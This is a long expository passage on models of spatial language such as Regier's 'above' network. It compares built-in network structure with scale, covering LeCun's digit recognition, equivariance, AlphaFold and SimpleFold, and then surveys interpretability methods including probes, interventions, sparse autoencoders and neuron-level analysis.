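Suppose the landmark consists of three points in a row, at (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0), the trajector is at (2, 1), and λ is 1. The focus is the point at (2, 0), directly under the trajector, so σ is 1. The three points receive attention of 0.14, 0.37 and 1, and their vectors to the trajector are (2, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The weighted sum is about (0.64, 1.50), which is 23 degrees from vertical. This is between the line joining the closest points, which is vertical, and the line joining the centres, which is at 45 degrees.

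If the trajector rises to (2, 4), σ becomes 4 and attention spreads more evenly along the row. The sum is about 12 degrees from vertical, close to the 14 degrees of the line between the centres. The balance between the two orientations changes with distance, although the formula contains neither orientation.

Both main ingredients had support from outside the study of spatial words. Psychologists had found that people need attention to judge spatial relations, and neuroscientists had found that groups of neurons in the motor cortex represent the direction of an arm movement as a sum of vectors.

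In seven experiments, Regier and Carlson compared people's ratings with the predictions of the vector-sum model and three rivals. One rival used only the landmark's bounding box. Another combined the proximal and centre-of-mass orientations, and the third added information about height to that combination. The ratings supported the vector-sum model over all three rivals. A good fit was not guaranteed, because each model had only a few adjustable parameters and the models made different predictions for particular pictures.

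The model assumes that attention moves from the landmark to the trajector, but experiments published in 2012 and 2015 suggested that it may move the other way. Kluth, Burigo and Knoeferle (2016), in *Shifts of Attention During Spatial Language Comprehension*, built a version with the direction reversed, which fitted the original ratings equally well. The ratings therefore support a weighted sum of vectors much more strongly than a particular sequence of attention. This is a small example of Massaro's problem, and the solution is to collect another kind of evidence, such as eye movements.

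The original formula also leaves out what objects are for. When people place a picture of a toothpaste tube above a toothbrush, they tend to put it over the bristles rather than the middle of the brush. Researchers extended the model to cover this by giving extra attention to the part of the landmark that matters for its use.

Richter, Lins and Schöner (2021), in *A neural dynamic model of the perceptual grounding of spatial and movement relations*, start from a theory of how activity develops in populations of neurons. Their model covers movement as well as position. Unlike Regier's network, it can both interpret phrases, for example using "the cup to the left of the computer" to select one of two cups, and describe a scene in words.

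### Explaining vocabularies by their efficiency

None of these models of "above" explains why languages have the sets of spatial words they do. Regier returned to this question in *Spatial terms reflect near-optimal spatial categories* (Khetarpal, Majid and Regier, 2009), which argues that spatial vocabularies are close to the best possible ways of dividing up spatial meanings.

The argument starts from people's judgements of how similar spatial relations are to each other. A good vocabulary uses the same word for similar relations and different words for dissimilar ones. In earlier work on colour, Regier and colleagues scored a vocabulary by adding the similarity of every pair of colours that share a word to the dissimilarity of every pair that do not.

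In a small example, the three scenes are a cup on a table, a book on a shelf and an apple in a bowl. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity between cup and book is 0.8, between cup and apple 0.3, and between book and apple 0.2. A language that groups the cup with the book scores 0.8 + 0.7 + 0.8 = 2.3, while one that groups the cup with the apple scores 0.3 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.3. With many more scenes, several different groupings can score near the maximum.

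Khetarpal and colleagues found that the spatial terms of nine diverse languages came close to the optimum. This finding accounts for the differences between languages and the tendencies they share. It also avoids Tabor's objection to the first of Regier's predictions. How similar people find two scenes does not determine which words a language uses for them, so the vocabularies could have fallen far from the optimum.

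The account would be circular if people judged scenes to be similar because their language used the same word for them. Carstensen tested this by asking speakers of Chichewa, a Bantu language, and Máíhɨki, a language of the Peruvian Amazon, to sort pictures of spatial relations into piles. An earlier study had done the same with English and Dutch speakers. The four languages differ greatly in how finely they divide spatial relations, but their speakers sorted the pictures about equally finely. The Chichewa and Máíhɨki speakers' piles also matched a universal account better than they matched the speakers' own languages. That account balances having informative categories against having few of them.

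The linguist Stephen Levinson objected in 2012 that the efficiency account does not explain "where our categories come from". It describes the result but not a process that would produce it. Carstensen answered with an experiment in which one person learns an invented set of spatial categories and then labels scenes for the next person to learn from, and so on down a chain. Over successive generations, the categories became more informative and more like those of natural languages. Some of the resemblance may come from the participants' own language, but the experiment shows that ordinary learning and transmission can make a vocabulary more informative.

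The efficiency account has no network or structural devices. It takes the similarity of scenes as given, so it cannot explain how anyone recognises that a cup is on a table, and its evidence comes mainly from relations such as contact and containment, not from events such as passing through. The devices in Regier's network could help explain why people find two scenes similar, while efficiency explains why a language groups them as it does. But efficiency also offers an alternative to the original claim that perception limits which spatial vocabularies are possible. A vocabulary may be missing from the world's languages because it would be inefficient, even though people could perceive and learn all its distinctions.

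### Constraints taken from the brain

Even when a network learns its structure through training, that structure can restate its designers' assumptions. NETtalk's hidden units learned to separate vowels from consonants, but Paul Verschure pointed out in 1990 that the designers had given the output units a code for speech sounds that already contained this distinction.

The same problem recurred on a much larger scale with grid cells, neurons in rats and other mammals that fire whenever the animal reaches any of a set of places arranged in a regular triangular grid. Researchers trained networks to track position from speed and direction of movement, and some hidden units developed similar grids. This suggested that brains have grid cells because they are a good way to track position.

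Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks with different designs to keep track of position. Most learned to do so, but only about a tenth of those developed units that resembled grid cells. The grids depended on particular choices, with little biological justification, about how to encode the position the network had to report. One of these choices also determined the spacing of the grid.

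Varying the design undermined the explanation here, whereas it had strengthened Plaut and Shallice's because their result survived. The task alone does not produce grid cells, so the networks that had them are poor evidence about why brains have them. The assumption responsible was harder to notice than one of Regier's devices because it was part of the training target and looked like a technical detail.

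*Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) shows what a better-founded constraint can achieve. Its network models 64 types of cell in the fruit fly's motion-detection pathways and takes its architecture from a connectome, a measured map of the connections between neurons. The map fixes which cells connect to which, but not how individual neurons and synapses behave. The researchers left these properties as 734 adjustable numbers, shared among more than 45,000 model neurons, and trained them so that the network could detect movement in video.

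The network was not trained on recordings of neural activity, but its predictions of how the cells respond agreed with measurements from 26 studies. Neither the wiring diagram nor the task specified those responses, so the agreement is evidence that the two together capture something about how the fly sees motion. Regier's evidence was much less direct, because nobody had measured a circuit that compares a trajector with a landmark, and no comparable wiring diagram exists for the parts of the human brain that handle spatial words.

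Even a complete wiring diagram may not be enough to determine a network's activity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) trained one artificial network to reproduce the output of another that had the same connections but different single-neuron properties. The trained network often produced the right output with different internal activity. Adding recordings from a small subset of the neurons removed most of this ambiguity. The fly's visual system may be a favourable case, because Lappalainen and colleagues found that wiring is more informative when each neuron connects to relatively few others.

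## What built-in structure costs and saves in performance

Building structure into a network limits what it can learn. If the limits suit the task, the network needs fewer training examples because the designer has already excluded some wrong answers. Limits that don't suit the task cause errors that more examples won't fix. Espinosa Zarlenga's bird classifier had this problem when it could use only an incomplete list of attributes.

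### Bias and variance

Statisticians explain this trade-off by dividing a learner's error into two parts. Imagine training the same learner many times, each time on a new sample of examples. Bias is the difference between its average answer and the true one. Variance measures how much its answers change from one sample to the next. The expected squared error is

error = bias² + variance

Suppose a learner has to estimate how well "above" describes a trajector 30 degrees to the left of vertical and one 30 degrees to the right. It learns from people's ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, which vary around the true value with a variance of 0.04. An unconstrained learner estimates each side from that side's ratings alone. With n ratings per side, each estimate is unbiased and has a variance of 0.04/n.

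A learner constrained to be symmetric between the two sides averages all 2n ratings, which halves the variance to 0.02/n. One of Regier's orientation units has the same symmetry if it is tuned to straight up, because its activation depends only on how far the trajector is from vertical.

If the true value is 0.6 on both sides, the assumption is correct and the constrained learner has no bias either. But if the true values are 0.7 on the left and 0.5 on the right, its average answer is still 0.6 for both. The bias is 0.1 on each side, which adds 0.01 to the squared error.

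| Ratings per side | Error without the constraint | Error with the constraint, if correct | Error with the constraint, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 100 | 0.0004 | 0.0002 | 0.0102 |

Compared with no constraint, the correct constraint halves the error at every sample size, although the error is already very small after 100 ratings. The wrong constraint reduces the error with one rating per side, makes no difference with two, and increases it with more, because it keeps the error from falling below 0.01.

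More training data doesn't help when the built-in structure is wrong or leaves out something the task needs. For example, more films would not help Regier's network learn the compass terms of Guugu Yimithirr.

### LeCun's handwritten digits

In *Generalization and Network Design Strategies* (1989), Yann LeCun showed the benefit of a suitable constraint by training five networks to recognise handwritten digits. He used only 320 images for training and 160 for testing, each 16 by 16 pixels.

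| Network | Adjustable weights | Errors on the test |
|---|---|---|
| No hidden layer | 2,570 | 20% |
| One hidden layer, connected to every pixel | about 3,200 | 13% |
| Two hidden layers, each unit connected to a small patch | 1,226 | 11.5% |
| Small patches, shared weights in the first hidden layer | 1,132 | 6% |
| Small patches, shared weights in both hidden layers | 1,060 | 1.6% |

Units that share weights detect the same pattern in different places, as in the earlier T and C network. Every network had more weights than training images, so the training data left much undetermined, which the constraints helped to settle. Sharing also allowed more detectors without many more weights. The last network had about 5,200 links but only 1,060 weights.

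The test suited this constraint particularly well, which lets a network recognise a pattern wherever it appears. One person had drawn all the digits, and LeCun had copied each drawing to four horizontal positions.

### Spatial words with fewer built-in detectors

Regier's detectors need two clearly labelled shapes on an empty background. Hogan and colleagues wanted a model that could eventually handle cluttered scenes, so they replaced the detectors with a mechanism for selective attention. When the model receives the phrase "circle above square", the word "circle" directs attention to the circle, which becomes the trajector. Attention then moves to the square, which becomes the landmark.

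The units that learn the spatial words receive input from a 30-by-30 map of the scene. In the full design, their connections are random, with nearby points more likely to be connected than distant ones. For their simulations, Hogan and colleagues used units whose response falls off smoothly with distance from a central point, and trained them to recognise "above". The target was 1 for good examples and 0 for clear counterexamples:

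| Position of the trajector | Output for "above" |
|---|---|
| Directly above | 0.97 |
| Right | 0.07 |
| Left | 0.09 |
| Below | 0.06 |
| Above and to the right (two scenes) | 0.36 and 0.30 |
| Above and to the left | 0.58 |

The network therefore learned a graded sense of "above" without a built-in measure of angle. It gave a higher output for the upper left than for the upper right, and its design doesn't force it to treat the two sides alike. However, the positions are approximate, so the scenes may not have been exact mirror images.

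Having less structure made other parts of the task harder. Hogan and colleagues trained the network on about as many labelled counterexamples as positive examples, whereas Regier's network had only implicit negatives. They also could not represent "in" this way. They expected the model to need attention to reveal a change over time, while Regier's map comparison detects inclusion in a single frame. They did not test the model on cluttered scenes, so the main advantage they hoped for remained a prediction.

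Gasser and Colunga, at Indiana University, departed from Regier's design for a different reason. They wanted to model how spatial concepts develop before a child knows any words, and how words then change those concepts. *A Model of the Acquisition of Spatial-Relation Concepts and Words* reports a test of part of their system with "on", "under", "left" and "right".

Children understand "under" and "on top of" at about 16 months but learn "left" and "right" much later. Colunga-Leal and Gasser attribute this to the extra cues that come with the first two relations. An object on top of another is usually the smaller and easier to move, while an object under another is often hidden by it. Left and right have no such cues, and they swap when the viewer walks round to the other side.

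The network's input was a three-by-three picture and three other signals, which could represent size, movability and visibility. After two passes through the training patterns, it gave the correct word for every "on" and "under" scene but for only 55 per cent of the "left" and "right" scenes. For most of the remaining scenes it gave the wrong word, and for the others it gave none.

The 55 per cent score supports the model because children have the same difficulty, although an engineer would consider it poor. Regier's orientation units give no reason to expect this difficulty, since they can be tuned to the horizontal as easily as to the vertical. But Colunga-Leal and Gasser chose which signals would accompany each word, so the result shows that their explanation could work, but not that children's experience contains these patterns. They also left generalisation to unfamiliar objects for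 later work.

The designers of the Indiana network removed Regier's built-in knowledge of geometry but added knowledge of what a relation is. The network needed hand-wired "relation units", each a cluster of simpler units that responds to two distinct objects and keeps track of which is which. Gasser and Colunga explain why ordinary links are not enough. Suppose a network has to learn that the higher of two objects is usually the smaller. A link from "high" to "small" would instead mean that high objects are small. The network has to connect the relation "higher than" with the relation "smaller than", so it needs units that stand for relations.

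### Learning spatial relations from captions

Vision-language models, which learn from large collections of pictures and text, usually have no component designed for spatial relations. Early models had trouble with these relations, as the captioning networks had. *What's "up" with vision-language models?* (Kamath, Hessel and Chang, 2023) tested 18 models on sets of photographs in which the objects stayed the same and only their arrangement changed, so recognising the objects did not help a model choose the right preposition. One model that nearly matched people on general questions about pictures scored 56 per cent, compared with 99 per cent for people.

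*Visual Spatial Reasoning* (Liu, Emerson and Collier, 2023) covered 66 spatial relations. People correctly judged whether a caption was true or false about 95 per cent of the time, compared with about 70 per cent for the best models and 50 per cent for guessing. These scores are too old to show what models can do in 2026.

The failures occurred because the training data contained little reliable information about spatial relations, as Kamath and colleagues found in a widely used collection of captioned pictures. People seldom mention that a cup is to the left of a plate, and when they do, they may mean their own left or someone else's. A network with a built-in measure of direction needs only enough examples to link a word to that measure, while a network without one must also learn direction itself from examples in which it matters.

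### Does the advantage disappear with scale?

If structure mainly makes up for a lack of data, its value should decline as data and computation grow. This is what the bitter lesson would lead one to expect. Researchers have tested it most carefully with symmetry, because a designer can often be certain that a symmetry is correct. If someone rotates a scene of colliding blocks, including the direction of gravity, the outcome rotates with it. A network is equivariant if its architecture guarantees this behaviour:

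f(rotated input) = rotated f(input)

An ordinary network has to learn this from examples. Its trainer can help by randomly rotating the training scenes (data augmentation).

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024) compared two transformers, only one of which was equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts in position. Both had to predict the next positions of three to ten rigid objects in simulated scenes, given their positions at two earlier moments.

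In the main experiment, data were practically unlimited and the computation used for training ranged from 10^16 to 10^19 arithmetic operations. The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's at every budget. The best achievable errors for a computation budget C followed these curves:

- ordinary network: 1.03 / C^0.268
- equivariant network: 0.14 / C^0.236

On the first curve, halving the error takes about 13 times as much computation, so the built-in symmetry saved a great deal of computation. The ordinary network's error falls slightly faster, and if the curves were extended they would meet at around 10^27 operations, a hundred million times the largest amount tested. The difference between the exponents is within the margin of error, so the results are also compatible with an advantage that never shrinks, like that of the correct constraint in the ratings example.

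With limited data, the ordinary network matched the equivariant network when it was trained with augmentation for thousands of passes through the data. Without augmentation, it fell far behind as the training set shrank. Augmentation made no difference when training used each scene only once.

Comparing the networks by operation count favours the equivariant one, because its software used the hardware less efficiently. Brehmer and colleagues report that training time could differ by up to a factor of ten between models with the same operation count, which could cancel most of the saving. The ordinary network also had considerable built-in structure. For example, both networks had to move each object as a rigid whole, which substantially improved their predictions in early tests. Brehmer and colleagues add that architectures designed for this specific problem still outperform both.

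Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found that the advantage can grow. Their networks learned to predict the energy of a molecule and the forces on its atoms from 34 million examples. They compared an unconstrained network with three that build in geometry in increasingly elaborate ways:

| Network | Exponent for computation | Reduction in error from ten times the computation |
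|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 0.14 | 28% |
| Equivariant, with simple vectors | 0.17 | 33% |
| Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.26 | 44% |
| Equivariant, with more detailed geometric features | 0.40 | 60% |

The gap also widened when measured in training time instead of operations, so slower software does not explain the result away. But the four networks differ in more than symmetry, such as in how many atoms they process together. In a cleaner comparison within the last design, more detailed geometric features also improved the exponent.

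Ngo and Ravanbakhsh added five rotated copies of every example to the unconstrained network's training data. This multiplied the training compute by six but did not change the exponent or close the gap. Each of their models was small enough for a single graphics processor, so the trend may not continue for much larger models.

The constraint in these two studies is exactly right, which is the most favourable case for built-in structure. Human knowledge of chess strategy or speech sounds is only approximately right, and an approximate constraint hurts performance once there is enough data to do better without it. Many of Sutton's examples involve approximate knowledge, so the symmetry results do not contradict them.

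A network that has learned a symmetry may also differ from one that has it built in, even if their scores match. *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (2026) reports that augmentation with every rotation closed the gap in performance but never made the symmetry exact. *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026) found that an ordinary network trained with augmentation missed a target that the equivariant network reached, unless the ordinary network also averaged its answers over rotated copies of each test input, which is itself a built-in constraint applied after training.

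A network that is exactly equivariant to rotation is easier to analyse, because someone can check its answer for one orientation of an input and infer the answers for all the others. If the network has only learned the symmetry, they have to test the other orientations, and may miss one where it fails.

### How AlphaFold lost some of its structure

AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, is the best-known case of designers removing structure from a successful network. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds up, and AlphaFold predicts the three-dimensional position of each of its atoms.

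One of the two places where AlphaFold 2 has built-in geometry is its main section, which stores information about every pair of amino acids and updates it in triangles (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). If A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C, so information about two sides of a triangle helps to determine the third. The network learns how to use this information, but its designers chose which pairs it would combine.

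A second section, the structure module, turned the information about pairs into a shape. It treated each amino acid as a rigid body with a position and orientation, and its calculations were equivariant to rotations of the whole protein.

Abramson, Adler and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3*, replaced the structure module with a simpler one. The new module starts from random atom positions and repeatedly removes noise to produce a structure. It has no rigid bodies and no built-in symmetry.

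One reason for the change was that AlphaFold 3 had to handle DNA, RNA, drugs and metal ions as well as proteins. A representation designed for amino acids suits proteins but is awkward for other molecules. Abramson and colleagues had also found that removing most of the complexity of AlphaFold 2's structure module had "only a modest effect" on accuracy.

AlphaFold 3 predicted proteins and their interactions more accurately than its predecessor. This does not show that removing structure improved it, because Abramson and colleagues changed the main section and the training procedure as well. The new design also brought new kinds of error:

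- **Mirror images.** Many molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. AlphaFold 3 got the handedness wrong in 4.4 per cent of cases on a test of how small molecules bind to proteins, although its input included reference structures with the correct handedness. In AlphaFold 2, the main source of handedness was a training error that compared atom positions from the viewpoint of each rigid body.
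- **Overlapping atoms.** The model sometimes puts two atoms in the same place, and in extreme cases entire chains overlap.
- **Invented order.** Some parts of proteins have no fixed shape, but AlphaFold 3 may give them a plausible one. Abramson and colleagues reduced this by training it partly on predictions from an earlier version of AlphaFold, which draws such regions as long loose loops.

The third remedy passes on some of the older network's behaviour through the training data instead of the architecture.

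AlphaFold 3 simplified its structure module but kept most of the built-in structure in its main section, where the processing of pairs is largely unchanged. *SeedFold* (2025) suggests why the structure module needed built-in structure least. It describes the module as a "translator" that converts information about pairs into coordinates, a relatively easy task because the pairs already largely determine the shape. Doubling the number of layers in that module helped less than enlarging the representation of pairs.

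Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, went further and removed the triangles and the representation of pairs altogether. Their model consists of standard transformer layers and learns rotational symmetry from randomly rotated examples. The following scores measure how well predicted shapes match the real ones, with 1 for a perfect match:

| Model | CAMEO22 test | CASP14 test (harder) |
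|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion parameters | 0.837 | 0.720 |
| SimpleFold, 100 million parameters | 0.803 | 0.611 |

SimpleFold is close to AlphaFold 2 on the easier test and well behind on the harder one. But AlphaFold 2 also looks up related proteins in a database, which SimpleFold does not. ESMFold is a fairer comparison because, like SimpleFold, it gets its sequence information from a protein language model, but unlike SimpleFold, it explicitly represents pairs of amino acids. SimpleFold does slightly worse than ESMFold on one test and slightly better on the other. SimpleFold improves as it gets larger, especially on the harder test, as Sutton would expect.

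The result depends on data produced by models with more built-in structure. Laboratories have determined the shapes of relatively few proteins, and SimpleFold trained on about 160,000 of these. Its largest version also trained on nearly nine million shapes predicted by other models, mainly AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. A general-purpose network can therefore learn to predict much of what the specialised models predict, but this experiment does not show that it could have done so without their predictions to train on.

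In late 2026, most leading models still used triangles. Moradzadeh, Fauber and colleagues (2026), in *Triangles Are All You Need*, cite experiments in which removing them reduced accuracy. But triangles require a lot of computation. Every pair of amino acids has to be combined with every possible third, so doubling the length of a protein multiplies the work by eight. Moradzadeh and colleagues designed an operation that still combines information in threes, but for which doubling the length multiplies the work by little more than four. It trained 2.8 times as fast, on average, as an optimised version of AlphaFold's triangle attention.

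### Training a bias into an ordinary network

A designer can also give a network a preference without building it into the architecture, as McCoy and Griffiths (2025) did for language in *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*. They call the preference an inductive bias, meaning whatever leads a learner to generalise one way rather than another when the examples allow both. This differs from statistical bias, which is an error, although a strong inductive bias that does not suit the task will cause such errors.

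One Bayesian model of language learning assigns a probability to every language it can describe before it sees any examples. It builds languages from a small set of basic operations and gives simpler combinations higher probability. It can learn an artificial language from a few examples, but it is too slow and restrictive to learn from ordinary English text.

McCoy and Griffiths transferred its preferences to a standard recurrent network in three steps:

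1. They used the Bayesian model to generate many artificial languages, with the languages it prefers appearing more often.
2. They let the network practise learning one of these languages from a small sample, then tested it on further strings from the same language.
3. They adjusted the weights it had started from so that the same practice would have produced a better result, and repeated the process with another language.

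The result is a set of starting weights that make languages like those in the practice set easy to learn, without encoding any particular language. The architecture does not change.

From these starting weights, the network could learn new artificial languages from few examples, much like the Bayesian model, but it learned them far faster. McCoy and Griffiths then trained it on English, which the Bayesian model could not handle. The network did better on recursion (a phrase containing another phrase of the same kind) and priming (earlier text making some continuations more likely) than the same network with ordinary starting weights.

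This method does less harm when the built-in assumption is wrong. In the ratings example, the constrained learner could never give different answers for left and right. A learner that only started with a preference for equal answers could lose that preference after enough contrary ratings. It would therefore have most of the constraint's advantage with few examples and little of its disadvantage with many. Training can likewise move McCoy and Griffiths's network away from its starting weights when English does not fit the Bayesian model's assumptions.

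But the bias is harder to find in the network than in the Bayesian model it came from. The Bayesian model's list of basic operations shows which languages it favours. In the trained network, the same preferences are spread across the starting weights, and no unit or link corresponds to a particular operation. Further training changes those weights and may erase any of these preferences.

A designer could treat Regier's problem the same way by inventing many spatial vocabularies based on angles, contact and inclusion, then training an ordinary network to learn each one. The network might then learn Mixtec or English from a few films. But someone would have to examine its hidden units or test it on new vocabularies to find out whether it had learned to measure angles.

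## Can an unconstrained network be analysed after training instead?

A designer who builds an angle detector into a network doesn't have to search for one after training. But there is much less reason to build such parts in if researchers can work out what any trained network has learned. Hinton worked out what his family-tree network had learned by looking at its weights. The networks of 2026 have billions of weights, so researchers need other methods to analyse them.

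### Probing

One method tests whether a network's activations contain a particular quantity. Suppose an ordinary network has learned "above" from pictures, and an analyst suspects that it measures angles. The analyst shows it scenes with known angles, records the hidden activations h, and trains a separate small model, called a probe, to calculate the angle from them. A linear probe has the form

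ŷ = Wh + b

Training the probe adjusts W and b but leaves the original network unchanged. If the probe also gives accurate angles for new scenes, the activations contain the angle in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

*The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) trained probes on models with two main parts. A vision encoder converts each patch of a picture into a list of numbers, and a language model processes these lists together with the words of a question. Each picture contained three objects in a line, and the probes were trained to classify the object at a given patch as first, second or third. After training on 90 pictures, they were almost perfectly accurate on 30 new ones. They also gave consistent answers for patches of empty background within each strip that lined up with an object.

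However, a successful probe may reveal very little about what a network has learned. Suppose two hidden units in an untrained network have random weights and compute h₁ = x + 2y and h₂ = 3x − y from the coordinates of a point. The probe (h₁ + 2h₂)/7 still recovers x exactly. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) warns that probes and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. An analyst should therefore at least run the same probe on an untrained copy of the network.

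Probe results also depend on the choice of examples. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) reports accurate probes for "above", "below", "left" and "right" in a language model that processes only text. But the probes were trained on sentences that name the relation, such as "the watch is to the right of the radio", so they may have detected little more than the word.

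A network can also contain a quantity without using it. *Where Do Vision-Language Models Get Left and Right?* (Cui, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cites work in which a probe could tell which of two objects was further away even when the model's answer followed a misleading cue. A probe cannot detect this problem, because it shows only what information is present.

### Changing an activation

To test whether a network uses some information, researchers change it and see how the answer responds. In an interchange intervention, they run the network on two inputs, x and x′, and copy the activations of one layer ℓ from the second run into the first. The rest of the network then continues as usual:

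ŷ = f(x; h<sub>ℓ</sub> ← h<sub>ℓ</sub>(x′))

Cui, Prakash and colleagues used this method to find out how a model answers questions about the colour of a square in a row. In their example, the right answer for the first picture is the leftmost square, which is red, and for the second picture it is the third square, which is black. The third square in the first picture is blue. When the researchers copy an activation from the model's run on the second picture into its run on the first, the answer should change from red to blue if the activation encodes "third", or to black if it encodes the colour.

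In one model, copying the activation at the last word of the question had no effect in layers 0 to 19. In layers 20 to 22 it changed the answer to blue, and from layer 23 onwards it changed the answer to black. The model therefore seems to compute the square's position first and then look up its colour. This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because the hypotheses predict different answers.

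Interventions are harder to interpret when a question has only two possible answers, because almost any disturbance will sometimes produce the other answer. They can also miss a part that matters. Cui, Prakash and colleagues found that when spatial information from the vision encoder is degraded or missing, the language model can partly replace it. Someone who removed that information and saw little change might wrongly conclude that the model had not been using it.

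### Splitting activations into features

Probes and interventions work best when the analyst already suspects what a network computes. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find the relevant quantities without such a hypothesis.

Researchers developed this method because individual neurons (the field's usual name for hidden units) seemed hard to understand. One well-known neuron in an image network responded both to cats' faces and to the fronts of cars. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic (2023) concluded that individual neurons were not a natural unit for human understanding. The leading explanation for such mixed responses was superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own pattern across many neurons.

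A sparse autoencoder tries to recover those patterns. It is a second network, with a hidden layer much wider than the layer under study, and it represents each set of activations as a weighted sum of learned patterns:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Each d is a pattern, and each f, called a feature, measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping most features at zero. For example, if the patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activations (3, 4) could be 3 of the first pattern plus 4 of the second, or 5 of the third. Training favours using the third because it needs only one feature. Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including ones for DNA sequences and legal language.

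The sum is only approximate, and the part it leaves out can matter. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an autoencoder's approximation usually left a language model performing no better than one trained with less than a tenth of the computation. Features can also be less useful than their names suggest. *Methodological disaster zone*, a commentary from Stanford, notes that sparse autoencoders do worse than even simple methods on the AxBench benchmark.

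Explanations based on features aren't necessarily short either. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work that needed thousands of features and hundreds of thousands of links to explain a model's behaviour. The paper adds that such an explanation may partly reflect the analyst's choice of features rather than how the network works.

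### Single neurons reconsidered

In late 2026, several researchers argued that the move away from neurons had been a mistake. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls that neurons looked hard to interpret in early studies. In 2023, a rater gave the typical neuron in Anthropic's small model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could explain only about 1.7 per cent of neurons.

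Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, used better tools to examine newer models. He considered the positive and negative sides of each neuron's activation separately, because they often have different roles. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90 per cent of these sides had one main role, about 7 per cent had two related roles, and 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained.

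Many patterns that seemed unrelated had a common origin. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then also "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the trained neuron might think it combined two arbitrary patterns.

Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90 per cent figure depends on what counts as one job and whether weak activations are included. His colleagues Tigges, Kowal and others tested the idea more directly in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026). AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron they studied, and another model used the description to predict when the neuron would be active. That model was 95 per cent accurate at telling passages that activated the neuron from random text, which is a fairly easy comparison.

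In a harder test, the researchers switched a neuron off and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 per cent of the damage that such a replacement could repair. Smolensky had expected ordinary-language descriptions of hidden units to be imprecise, and these were imprecise but still useful. The agents could also write passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of existing text.

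In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied what a neuron contributes to a model's output, whereas most earlier work had focused on what makes a neuron active. They carried out the study in a fellowship programme at Anthropic. An active neuron adds a fixed list of numbers, multiplied by its activation, to the information passing through the model. Shone and Dunlap translated these lists into words with a tool called the J-lens. It builds on a technique for identifying concepts that a model is ready to put into words, which Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) described in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

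One neuron made the word "John" more likely in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking program (John the Ripper) and one about the author of a Gospel (John). Shone and Dunlap found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 per cent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron can still contribute different concepts on different occasions, so this does not mean that 99 per cent of neurons have a single meaning.

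They also switched neurons off to see where the model stores facts. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but those neurons generally represented related concepts. The representation was therefore both distributed and readable, which many connectionists of the 1980s would not have expected.

Other results support the return to neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons described a model's activity as sparsely as autoencoder features did. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) used neurons to detect harmful text. This generally worked better than a keyword search but worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

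However, an explanation made of readable neurons can still be too long to follow. Tigges and colleagues kept only the strongest 7.8 per cent of activations in the specialised parts of one model, and its prediction error rose by 2.9 per cent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 models needed for each token if their error could rise by the same 2.9 per cent. In the Gemma 3 family, the share needed fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest, but the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. Even if each neuron had an accurate description, nobody could read 286,000 descriptions to understand how the model processed one token.

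### "Left of" in a vision-language model

Spatial words allow a direct comparison with Regier's network. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, traced how 11 models represent where an object is. They placed pictures of objects at each position in a four-by-four grid, asked questions such as "Is there a dog?", and recorded the activations at the word for the object. They then subtracted that object's average over all 16 positions:

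spatial ID at (i, j) = activations at (i, j) − average activations

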